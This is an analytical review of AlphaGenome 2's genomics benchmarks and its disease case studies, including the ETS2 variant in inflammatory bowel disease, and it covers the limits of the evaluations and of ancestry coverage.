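AlphaGenome 1's predictions of how gene expression differs between tissues and cell types had a correlation of 0.57 with the measured differences. A score for AlphaGenome 2 would be comparable only if it came from the same genes and tracks. With hundreds of closely related cell types, the differences are smaller and the measurements noisier, so a better model could easily get a lower correlation.

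The gains seem to be concentrated in predicting gene expression and chromatin accessibility, where Gayoso and colleagues claim substantial advances in their abstract. They make no such claim for splicing, where AlphaGenome 1 already matched or beat most specialist models. Many of the new single-cell conditions also lack splicing data, so a researcher studying a splicing variant has less reason to expect an improvement.

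The microglia and artery muscle tests are the natural comparison for accessibility. In both, AlphaGenome 1 had to rely on tracks from related cells. AlphaGenome 2 should not need such substitutes, so its scores on these two datasets would be a fairly direct measure of how much a matching cell type helps.

### Enhancer–gene links

Gayoso and colleagues call AlphaGenome 2 state of the art at linking distant enhancers to their genes. This may be a smaller step than the result on eQTLs, because AlphaGenome 1 was already within 1% of the leading specialised model on experiments that switched off enhancers. If Gayoso and colleagues used the same experiments, AlphaGenome 2 needed to improve on AlphaGenome 1 by little more than 1% to take the lead.

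Gschwind and colleagues built the specialised model and call its final version ENCODE-rE2G. Besides the enhancer experiments, they tested such models on eQTLs and on 569 fine-mapped GWAS variants that other evidence connects to a probable causal gene. The three kinds of evidence have different weaknesses, so a model that leads on all three is more convincing than one that leads only on experiments in a single cell line. Switching off an enhancer proves that it affects the gene, but only in the cell line used. GWAS variants cover many tissues, but their links to genes are inferred.

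This matters because Gayoso and colleagues have used AlphaGenome 2 to predict enhancer–gene links across hundreds of human cell types. They acknowledge that researchers can edit DNA in its natural position only at a limited number of sites and in cell types that are easy to work with. Most cell types in their atlas have few or no experiments to check the predicted links against.

### Cells from new studies

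Gayoso and colleagues also tested the cell encoder on groups of donors that the model had not trained on, and report that AlphaGenome 2 outperformed specialised models trained directly on those donors' cells. This is probably the most impressive of the claims for which press coverage gave no score, because the specialised models could adapt to the dataset, including the quirks of its laboratory method, while AlphaGenome 2 had only a sample of cells to describe the context.

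Лищук describes a demonstration with cells from a study of a Covid mRNA vaccine. AlphaGenome 2 distinguished resting T cells from those the vaccine had activated. It also predicted that a genetic variant linked to severe Covid disrupts gene activity more strongly in the activated cells.

The two states are easy to tell apart because the model receives the cells' RNA as input, and activation changes a T cell's RNA considerably. The prediction about the variant is more interesting because it depends on how the model processes the DNA in each state. To confirm it, researchers would need to either study activated T cells from many people with and without the variant, or edit the variant into T cells and then activate them.

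The demonstration does not test the model on cells unlike those in the training data, the case Google DeepMind warns about. The T cells came from a new vaccine study, but the training data already include plenty of T cells. A tumour cell with a rearranged genome would be a much harder case.

### Were the comparisons fair?

Google DeepMind made the comparison fairer in one respect by first fine-tuning AlphaGenome 1 on single-cell data. The original model learned only from bulk data and has no tracks for many of the 28 cell types, which would have been its most obvious disadvantage. Because both models in the comparison had single-cell outputs, those outputs alone cannot explain the improvement from 16% to 30%.

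The training also differed. AlphaGenome 2 trained on single-cell data from the start, together with DNA methylation and more bulk data, whereas fine-tuning adapts a network that had already learned from bulk data. The TenK10K result compares the two complete systems, so it cannot separate the effect of the new architecture from that of the new data. In the ablations, conditioning only the decoder or output heads gave almost no improvement, which suggests that the data alone would not have been enough.

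Both versions trained on randomly mutated DNA during distillation, which gave AlphaGenome 1 part of its skill at predicting the direction of eQTL effects. If the team then fine-tuned AlphaGenome 1 on only the reference genome, the baseline may have lost some of that skill. Repeating the distillation after fine-tuning would have made the baseline stronger, but it would have taken much more compute.

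Google DeepMind also reports that AlphaGenome 2 beat two specialised single-cell models, most likely scooby and Decima. Newzroom dot Africa, 文婷 and Лищук give figures only for AlphaGenome 1, so their reports don't show how far below 16% the specialised models scored. Scooby and Decima both started from Borzoi, so beating them reflects a better underlying network as well as a better treatment of cell types.

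Whether TenK10K cells were among the 107 million training profiles matters less than one might expect, because AlphaGenome 2 never receives the donors' own DNA. Even training on every cell in TenK10K could not have taught it that people with a certain variant express a gene more strongly. Training on those cells could have taught it what each cell type looks like in this study and how the laboratory method distorts the measurements, which would help somewhat. Scooby had a similar advantage over Borzoi on OneK1K.

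### How far the labels can be trusted

The test treats fine-mapping results as the right answers, but some of them are wrong. If the fine-mapping model is correct, about one in 20 variants with a PIP of 0.95 is not causal. The test would mislabel these variants as causal, and a perfect sequence model would seem to miss them.

Errors among the controls may affect precision more. Suppose there are 9,000 controls with an average PIP of 0.005 (an invented figure), so about 45 of them are actually causal. If AlphaGenome 2 found 30% of these, as it does for the causal group, about 14 of its 33 apparent false alarms would be correct. The true precision would then be higher than 90%.

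Wrong labels usually affect all models in the test, so they are more likely to distort the percentages than to reverse the ranking. They also lower the score of a model that is more accurate than the fine-mapping, because the test counts every disagreement with the fine-mapping as the model's mistake.

The sizes of the effects are less reliable than their directions. Studies report associations that pass a threshold, and a variant is more likely to pass if chance has exaggerated its effect, a bias called the winner's curse. Suppose that a variant raises a gene's expression by 20%, the standard error is 5 percentage points, and the study reports only effects of at least 25% in either direction. Every reported estimate in the right direction then overstates the effect by at least a quarter. A reported estimate in the wrong direction would have to be off by at least 45 points, or nine standard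 errors, which practically never happens.

Cuomo and colleagues say that no independent dataset of comparable size was available to check for this bias. This is a reason to trust the TenK10K benchmark's tests of effect direction more than its tests that compare predicted and measured effect sizes.

The variants in the test are also not typical of all causal variants. Fine-mapping works best for common variants that have strong effects and are usually inherited with few other variants. Cuomo and colleagues found signals from rare variants for 47% of the genes, but they added up the effects of many rare variants, which shows that some of them affect the gene without identifying which ones. The benchmark therefore provides little evidence about how well models handle rare variants, even though these are one of the main reasons to use a sequence model.

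### Immune cells and other tissues

All the cells in TenK10K came from blood. According to Newzroom dot Africa, the cell profiles used to train AlphaGenome 2 cover 68 tissues, so the headline benchmark tests only a small part of the model's claimed predictive range.

Immune cells may also be an easy case. They are simple to collect, and researchers have measured them in many ways, so the model probably has better data for them than for most other cells. For a type of neuron with only RNA measurements, AlphaGenome 2 has to infer everything else, so its recall could be well below 30%.

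Predictions would be most valuable in tissues with little eQTL data, such as the brain and the pancreas, but these tissues are also the hardest to test because there is too little data to repeat the TenK10K test at this scale. Reporter assays are a partial substitute. The experiment in human neurons by Salomon and colleagues, in which AlphaGenome 1 did little better than guessing, would be a useful place to start.

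TenK10K also lacks cells from diseased tissue and from people of non-European ancestry, and Cuomo and colleagues call for more of both. AlphaGenome 2 does not learn patterns of linkage from a population, so it should transfer between ancestries better than statistics that depend on those patterns. In an earlier test, AlphaGenome 1 predicted variants' effects on accessibility well in an African-ancestry dataset. But TenK10K cannot be used to test predictions for variants that are absent or very rare among Europeans, and Newzroom dot Africa points out that Google DeepMind has not said how many of the training profiles come from people of African ancestry.

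No outside group appears to have published a test of AlphaGenome 2 by early December 2026, less than four weeks after its release. Some scientists have commented on it. 文婷 quotes one of them, Sarah Teichmann, a co-founder of the Human Cell Atlas, as excited that the model adapts to new single-cell data without retraining. An independent test on TenK10K would be practical even without the weights, because scoring 10,000 variants in all 28 cell types takes 280,000 scores, within the range Google DeepMind recommends for its online interface.

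## What cell-level predictions add to the study of disease

The TenK10K test measures how well AlphaGenome 2 finds variants that change gene expression in blood cells. A disease study starts from a stretch of DNA linked to an illness. Researchers must then work out which variant is responsible, which gene it affects, whether it raises or lowers that gene's activity, and in which cells. Google DeepMind's main example of AlphaGenome 2 predicting all four concerns inflammatory bowel disease. A British group had already found the answers by experiment, so the predictions can be compared with them.

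### A variant in a gene desert

Inflammatory bowel disease includes Crohn's disease and ulcerative colitis, and existing treatments do not help every patient, according to the Lister Institute's *James Lee's Nature paper unveils an ancient driver of inflammatory bowel disease* (2024). Lee, a group leader at the Francis Crick Institute in London, said in an interview with the laboratory reagent maker NEB that geneticists had known about the region behind his discovery for about 15 years. Population studies had also linked this region, on chromosome 21, to inflammatory diseases of the spine, bile ducts and large arteries. But the region is a gene desert, a long stretch of DNA without protein-coding genes, so it was unclear what a variant there could be doing.

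Lee's group published its explanation in *Nature* in June 2024. It deleted part of the region from human monocytes, white blood cells that can develop into macrophages. Macrophages engulf microbes and release signals that cause inflammation. As the edited cells turned into inflammatory macrophages, they produced less RNA from *ETS2*, the most distant of the candidate genes. The deleted DNA was therefore an enhancer for *ETS2*.

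The group searched for the variant with a reporter assay in macrophages, and the results pointed to a single-letter difference called rs2836882. The version that raises disease risk binds more strongly to PU.1, a transcription factor that monocytes and macrophages make. (The gene *SPI1* encodes PU.1, which also played a part in scooby's prediction for *TES* in monocytes.) Stronger binding makes the enhancer more active, which increases *ETS2* output.

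The researchers then found that macrophages without a working copy of *ETS2* had a weaker inflammatory response, and that raising *ETS2* in resting macrophages made them resemble those in inflamed tissue. A search of a database of drug effects suggested that MEK inhibitors, a class of cancer drugs, would counteract the effects of *ETS2*, and they did reduce inflammation in macrophages and in gut samples from patients. Alsoud, who reviewed the study for the European Crohn's and Colitis Organisation, cautions that MEK inhibitors are too toxic for long-term use. Delivering them only to macrophages might solve this problem, but researchers have yet to work out how.

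### Thirty minutes and a year and a half

Google DeepMind gave AlphaGenome 2 seven candidate variants from the region. People tend to inherit these variants together, so statistics alone could not separate them. According to 文婷, the model correctly identified the variant, the gene it affects and the type of immune cell. Лищук adds that the model predicted overactive *ETS2* in gut macrophages, so it also got the direction of the effect right.

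| Question | Lee's experiments | AlphaGenome 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Which variant is responsible? | rs2836882 | The same variant, out of seven |
| Which gene does it affect? | *ETS2* | *ETS2* |
| In which direction? | Increase | Increase |
| In which cells? | Macrophages | Gut macrophages |
| What does the gene do there? | Drives inflammation | Not something the model predicts |
| Could a drug counteract it? | MEK inhibitors, but they are toxic | Not something the model predicts |

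According to 文婷, Lee told *Nature* that the model took 30 minutes to produce an answer that had taken his group a year and a half of experiments. He had found AlphaGenome 1 of little use in his own lab. This may be partly because the *ETS2* case combines two of that model's known weaknesses, a distant enhancer and an effect that depends on cell type and state.

The 30 minutes cover only the first four rows of the table. AlphaGenome 2 predicts how a variant affects genes within a million letters of DNA, but extra ETS2 protein in a macrophage affects many genes across the genome. Without the later experiments, researchers would have known that the variant raises *ETS2* in macrophages, but not whether this causes inflammation or how to stop it. It also took large population studies to narrow the region down to the seven candidates the model started from.

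### Why a known answer is weaker evidence

AlphaGenome 2 could not have memorized Lee's result, because its training used reference genomes and no measured effects of variants. Luck is also an unlikely explanation. A random guess would pick the right variant out of seven 14% of the time, and both the right variant and the direction of its effect 7% of the time. Having to guess the gene and cell type as well would lower the odds further.

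The bigger problem is selection. Google DeepMind knew the answer and could choose which published case to present. Suppose that a model solves only 20% of such cases and its developers try it on ten. The chance that it gets at least one right is

1 − 0.8¹⁰ = 89%

Even a fairly poor model would usually provide a good example. Google DeepMind may have tried only this case, but a single success doesn't show how often the model would succeed elsewhere. Knowing the answer can also influence smaller decisions, such as which cell types to include and which score to rank the variants by. A researcher with an unsolved region has to make these decisions without knowing which will work.

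A new prediction that an experiment later confirms avoids most of these problems. AlphaGenome 1 has such a case, the *DNM1* variant that Google DeepMind described when it launched the Atlas. AlphaGenome 2 does not seem to have a published case yet. The most convincing test would be to publish predictions for several dozen unsolved disease regions before running the experiments, then report every result, including the failures.

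### Immune cells after vaccination

In the Covid vaccine demonstration, AlphaGenome 2 distinguished activated T cells from resting ones and predicted a larger variant effect in the activated cells. This goes further than the *ETS2* example because the model had not been trained on these cells. A few dozen cells are enough to describe a new state to the model, according to Europa Press' *Google presenta AlphaGenome 2, un modelo que predice el impacto del ADN* (2026).

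Cell-level predictions could be valuable because most eQTL studies of blood use samples from people who are not fighting an infection, so most of their T cells are resting. If a variant alters an enhancer that opens only after T cells are activated, such a study could miss the effect even with thousands of participants. AlphaGenome 2 needs only one sample of activated cells, which could come from a small study unrelated to genetics.

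But a T cell that responds to a vaccine differs in state from one in an infected lung, and a given variant may cause harm through other cell types. The *IFNAR2* variant from the reporter assay, for example, changed enhancer activity in a lung cell line. A larger predicted effect in activated T cells is a good reason to study those cells, but it does not show that they make Covid severe in people with the variant.

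### Type 2 diabetes

Many diseases, including type 2 diabetes, involve more than one cell type. *Genetic drivers of heterogeneity in type 2 diabetes pathophysiology* (2024) combined data from 2,535,601 people, 428,452 of whom had the disease. It found 1,289 independent genetic signals at 611 places in the genome and sorted them into eight clusters. The relevant DNA has open chromatin in different cell types depending on the cluster, including pancreatic islet cells, fat cells, cells that line blood vessels, and hormone-producing cells in the gut.

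Even the islets are a mixture of cell types. Their beta cells release insulin, which lowers blood sugar, while their alpha cells release glucagon, which raises it. A variant that makes both release more hormone could therefore have opposite effects on blood sugar, and measuring whole islets would not show which cell type matters. Predictions for each cell type could help, provided that AlphaGenome 2 can distinguish the two.

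文婷 reports that Google DeepMind has used AlphaGenome 2 on type 2 diabetes to narrow down the variants, genes and cell types worth testing in experiments. This is closer than the *ETS2* case to how most researchers would use the model, but it is weaker evidence because nobody knows the right answer for most of the 1,289 signals.

The computation is manageable. If each signal had 20 candidate variants (an invented average), scoring them all in ten cell types would produce about 258,000 scores, which is within the recommended range for the online interface. For many common variants, researchers will not need to run the model.

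### Precomputed links and scores

Gayoso and colleagues used AlphaGenome 2 to produce two resources covering hundreds of human cell types. The first lists predicted links between distant enhancers and their target genes across the whole genome. The second contains scores for nearly 7 million variants that are common or associated with a trait, and is meant to help researchers identify the probable causal variant in a region, the target gene, the direction of the effect and the cell states involved.

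The AlphaGenome Atlas covers all 9 billion possible single-letter changes, but the new scores cover fewer than one in a thousand of them. Most of the rare variants in a patient's genome won't have new scores, so researchers will have to compute them. The new scores are more useful for common diseases, where most candidates are common variants and the cell type is often the main unknown.

Researchers already had a large map of enhancer–gene links, published by Gschwind and colleagues in July 2026, with more than 92 million links in 1,458 samples, or about 63,000 per sample. Those predictions rely on measurements of open chromatin in each sample. AlphaGenome 2 can also make predictions for cell types with only RNA data, which extends the coverage but makes the links harder to check. A link that appears in both resources for similar cell types deserves more confidence than a link from only one,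 though the resources are not fully independent because both draw on public accessibility data.

Suppose a researcher has several candidate variants for an inflammatory disease and looks up three of them. The scores below are invented, but they follow the formulas that Google DeepMind recommends for accessibility and gene expression.

| Variant | Accessibility, macrophages | Accessibility, T cells | Linked gene | Expression of that gene, macrophages |
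|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.8 | +0.1 | Gene X | +0.30 |
| B | +0.1 | 0.0 | None | None |
| C | −0.6 | −0.7 | Gene Y | −0.02 |

Variant A is the best candidate. Its accessibility score corresponds to a rise of about 74% at the enhancer in macrophages, and its expression score corresponds to a rise of about 35% in gene X's expression. For variant C, the model predicts a clearly weaker enhancer in both cell types but almost no change in the expression of the linked gene, Y. If the enhancer is far from gene Y, this could be an underestimate, because AlphaGenome 1's expression scores shrank too much with distance and AlphaGenome 2's may too. Variant C should therefore be the next one tested after variant A.

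The researcher could then plan an experiment as follows:

1. Check whether the macrophage tracks are labelled as observed or imputed. If they are imputed, measure accessibility in normal macrophages before editing anything.
2. Edit variant A into human monocytes or stem cells and grow them into macrophages.
3. Measure the RNA of gene X. The prediction is an increase of roughly a third, which determines how many replicates are necessary.
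4. Make the same edit in T cells, where the model predicts little change. If gene X rises equally in both, the model was wrong about the cell type.
5. Test whether the change in gene X affects how the macrophages behave.

Cell-level predictions can greatly reduce the number of experiments needed. Seven variants and ten plausible cell types make 70 combinations to edit and measure, while testing only the two best variants in the two most likely cell types leaves four. According to 文婷, Google also plans to let AI agents use AlphaGenome 2 through its Antigravity software. This could automate the lookups but not the laboratory work.

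### High scores are more informative than low ones

*AlphaGenome 2 Maps Non-Coding DNA Mutations* (Yesil, 2026) suggests that drug developers use the predictions early to filter out unlikely targets. The TenK10K results better support using the predictions to choose promising variants than to discard others.

Take seven candidates, one of which is causal, so each has a 14% chance at the start. If the benchmark had one control for every causal variant, a flag raises this to 60%. The model leaves 70% of causal variants and 96.7% of the others unflagged, so by Bayes' rule the chance that an unflagged variant is causal is

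(1/7 × 0.70) / (1/7 × 0.70 + 6/7 × 0.967) = 11%

The absence of a flag therefore lowers the probability that a variant is causal only from 14% to 11%. A researcher who discards every unflagged variant would often discard the causal one. These probabilities depend on the benchmark's choice of controls, but with a recall of 30%, the absence of a flag is always weak evidence that a variant is not causal.

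Scoring each variant separately also leaves out any interaction between two variants in the same enhancer. Researchers can enter a DNA sequence with both changes, but AlphaGenome 1 had difficulty with such combinations.

Severely diseased tissue can also contain cell states unlike those in the training data, and the model may miss their distinctive features. Inflamed gut macrophages are a relatively favourable case because the model was trained on plenty of immune cell data. If the model predicts no effect in an unusual cell, the variant may have none, or the model may have treated the cell as a more familiar type.

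Google DeepMind has not validated AlphaGenome 2 for clinical use. Even a correct prediction is of little use for judging a patient's prognosis, since most people with a common risk variant never develop the disease. Scientific American similarly noted that AlphaGenome 1's results are hard to apply to individuals.

### Missing ancestries

Newzroom dot Africa raises the problem of ancestry, citing a 2025 review in *Frontiers in Genetics* which found that over 90% of the genome-wide association studies published by 2023 were of people of European descent. A 2022 study of blood pressure, for example, included about 1.03 million Europeans. African populations have the greatest genetic diversity, but studies of them are much smaller. The diabetes study is an exception, because 39.7% of its participants, or about a million people, were not of European ancestry.

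A variant that breaks a PU.1 motif should do so in anyone with the same surrounding DNA, so the imbalance in study populations is more likely to affect which variants researchers think to score than the scores themselves. A variant found mainly in African populations can only become "trait-associated" if someone has run a large enough study in those populations, and otherwise it may be missing from the 7 million precomputed scores. Researchers can still score it through the online interface, but they first need a reason to look at it.

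The standard procedure places a variant in the reference sequence, but a person may have other variants nearby that change its effect. This happens more often in populations with more genetic diversity. Users can enter a person's own sequence instead of the reference.

VariantFormer, a model from the research organisation Biohub, is instead trained on personal genomes, so it can learn from combinations of variants found in real people. According to Biohub's *Genomics research for all*, the training data pair whole genomes with RNA measurements from 2,330 donors of several ancestries, with about 21,000 samples from 54 tissues and seven cell lines. But the RNA measurements are bulk data, so VariantFormer lacks AlphaGenome 2's detail on cell types. A model trained on both personal genomes and single-cell data might do better than either, but few studies have collected both from a diverse group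 of donors.

Newzroom dot Africa also points out that Google DeepMind has not said where it hosts the service or what companies will pay. Both could affect how useful AlphaGenome 2 is to African laboratories, which cannot yet download the model and run it themselves.

### Reactions from scientists

Sarah Teichmann, a co-founder of the Human Cell Atlas, welcomed the model's ability to adapt without retraining and stressed that a small sample of cells is enough to predict how variants act in newly measured states. Her project has an interest in this, because its data helped train AlphaGenome 2 and the model gives researchers a new use for cell atlases that include few donors. Lee's reaction is stronger evidence about practical use, since he had spent a year and a half on the same problem and had not been impressed by AlphaGenome 1. However, he judged the new model on a case whose answer he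 already knew.

Yesil, a physician who specialises in clinical biochemistry, is more cautious. He considers the predictions useful for deciding what to test, but argues that an accurate model does not validate a drug target. The *ETS2* case supports his view. Lee's group knew the variant, the gene and the cell type, and had drugs that worked in the laboratory, but the drugs' toxicity was still an obstacle to treating patients.

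A researcher interviewed by Clinical Laboratory International thought AlphaGenome 1 was exceptionally good at tasks with rigid rules in the DNA, such as predicting splice sites, and expected it to replace older tools for them. The activity of an enhancer in one kind of immune cell follows much looser rules. Scientists might value AlphaGenome 2 because its developers report their largest gains in predicting this kind of activity.
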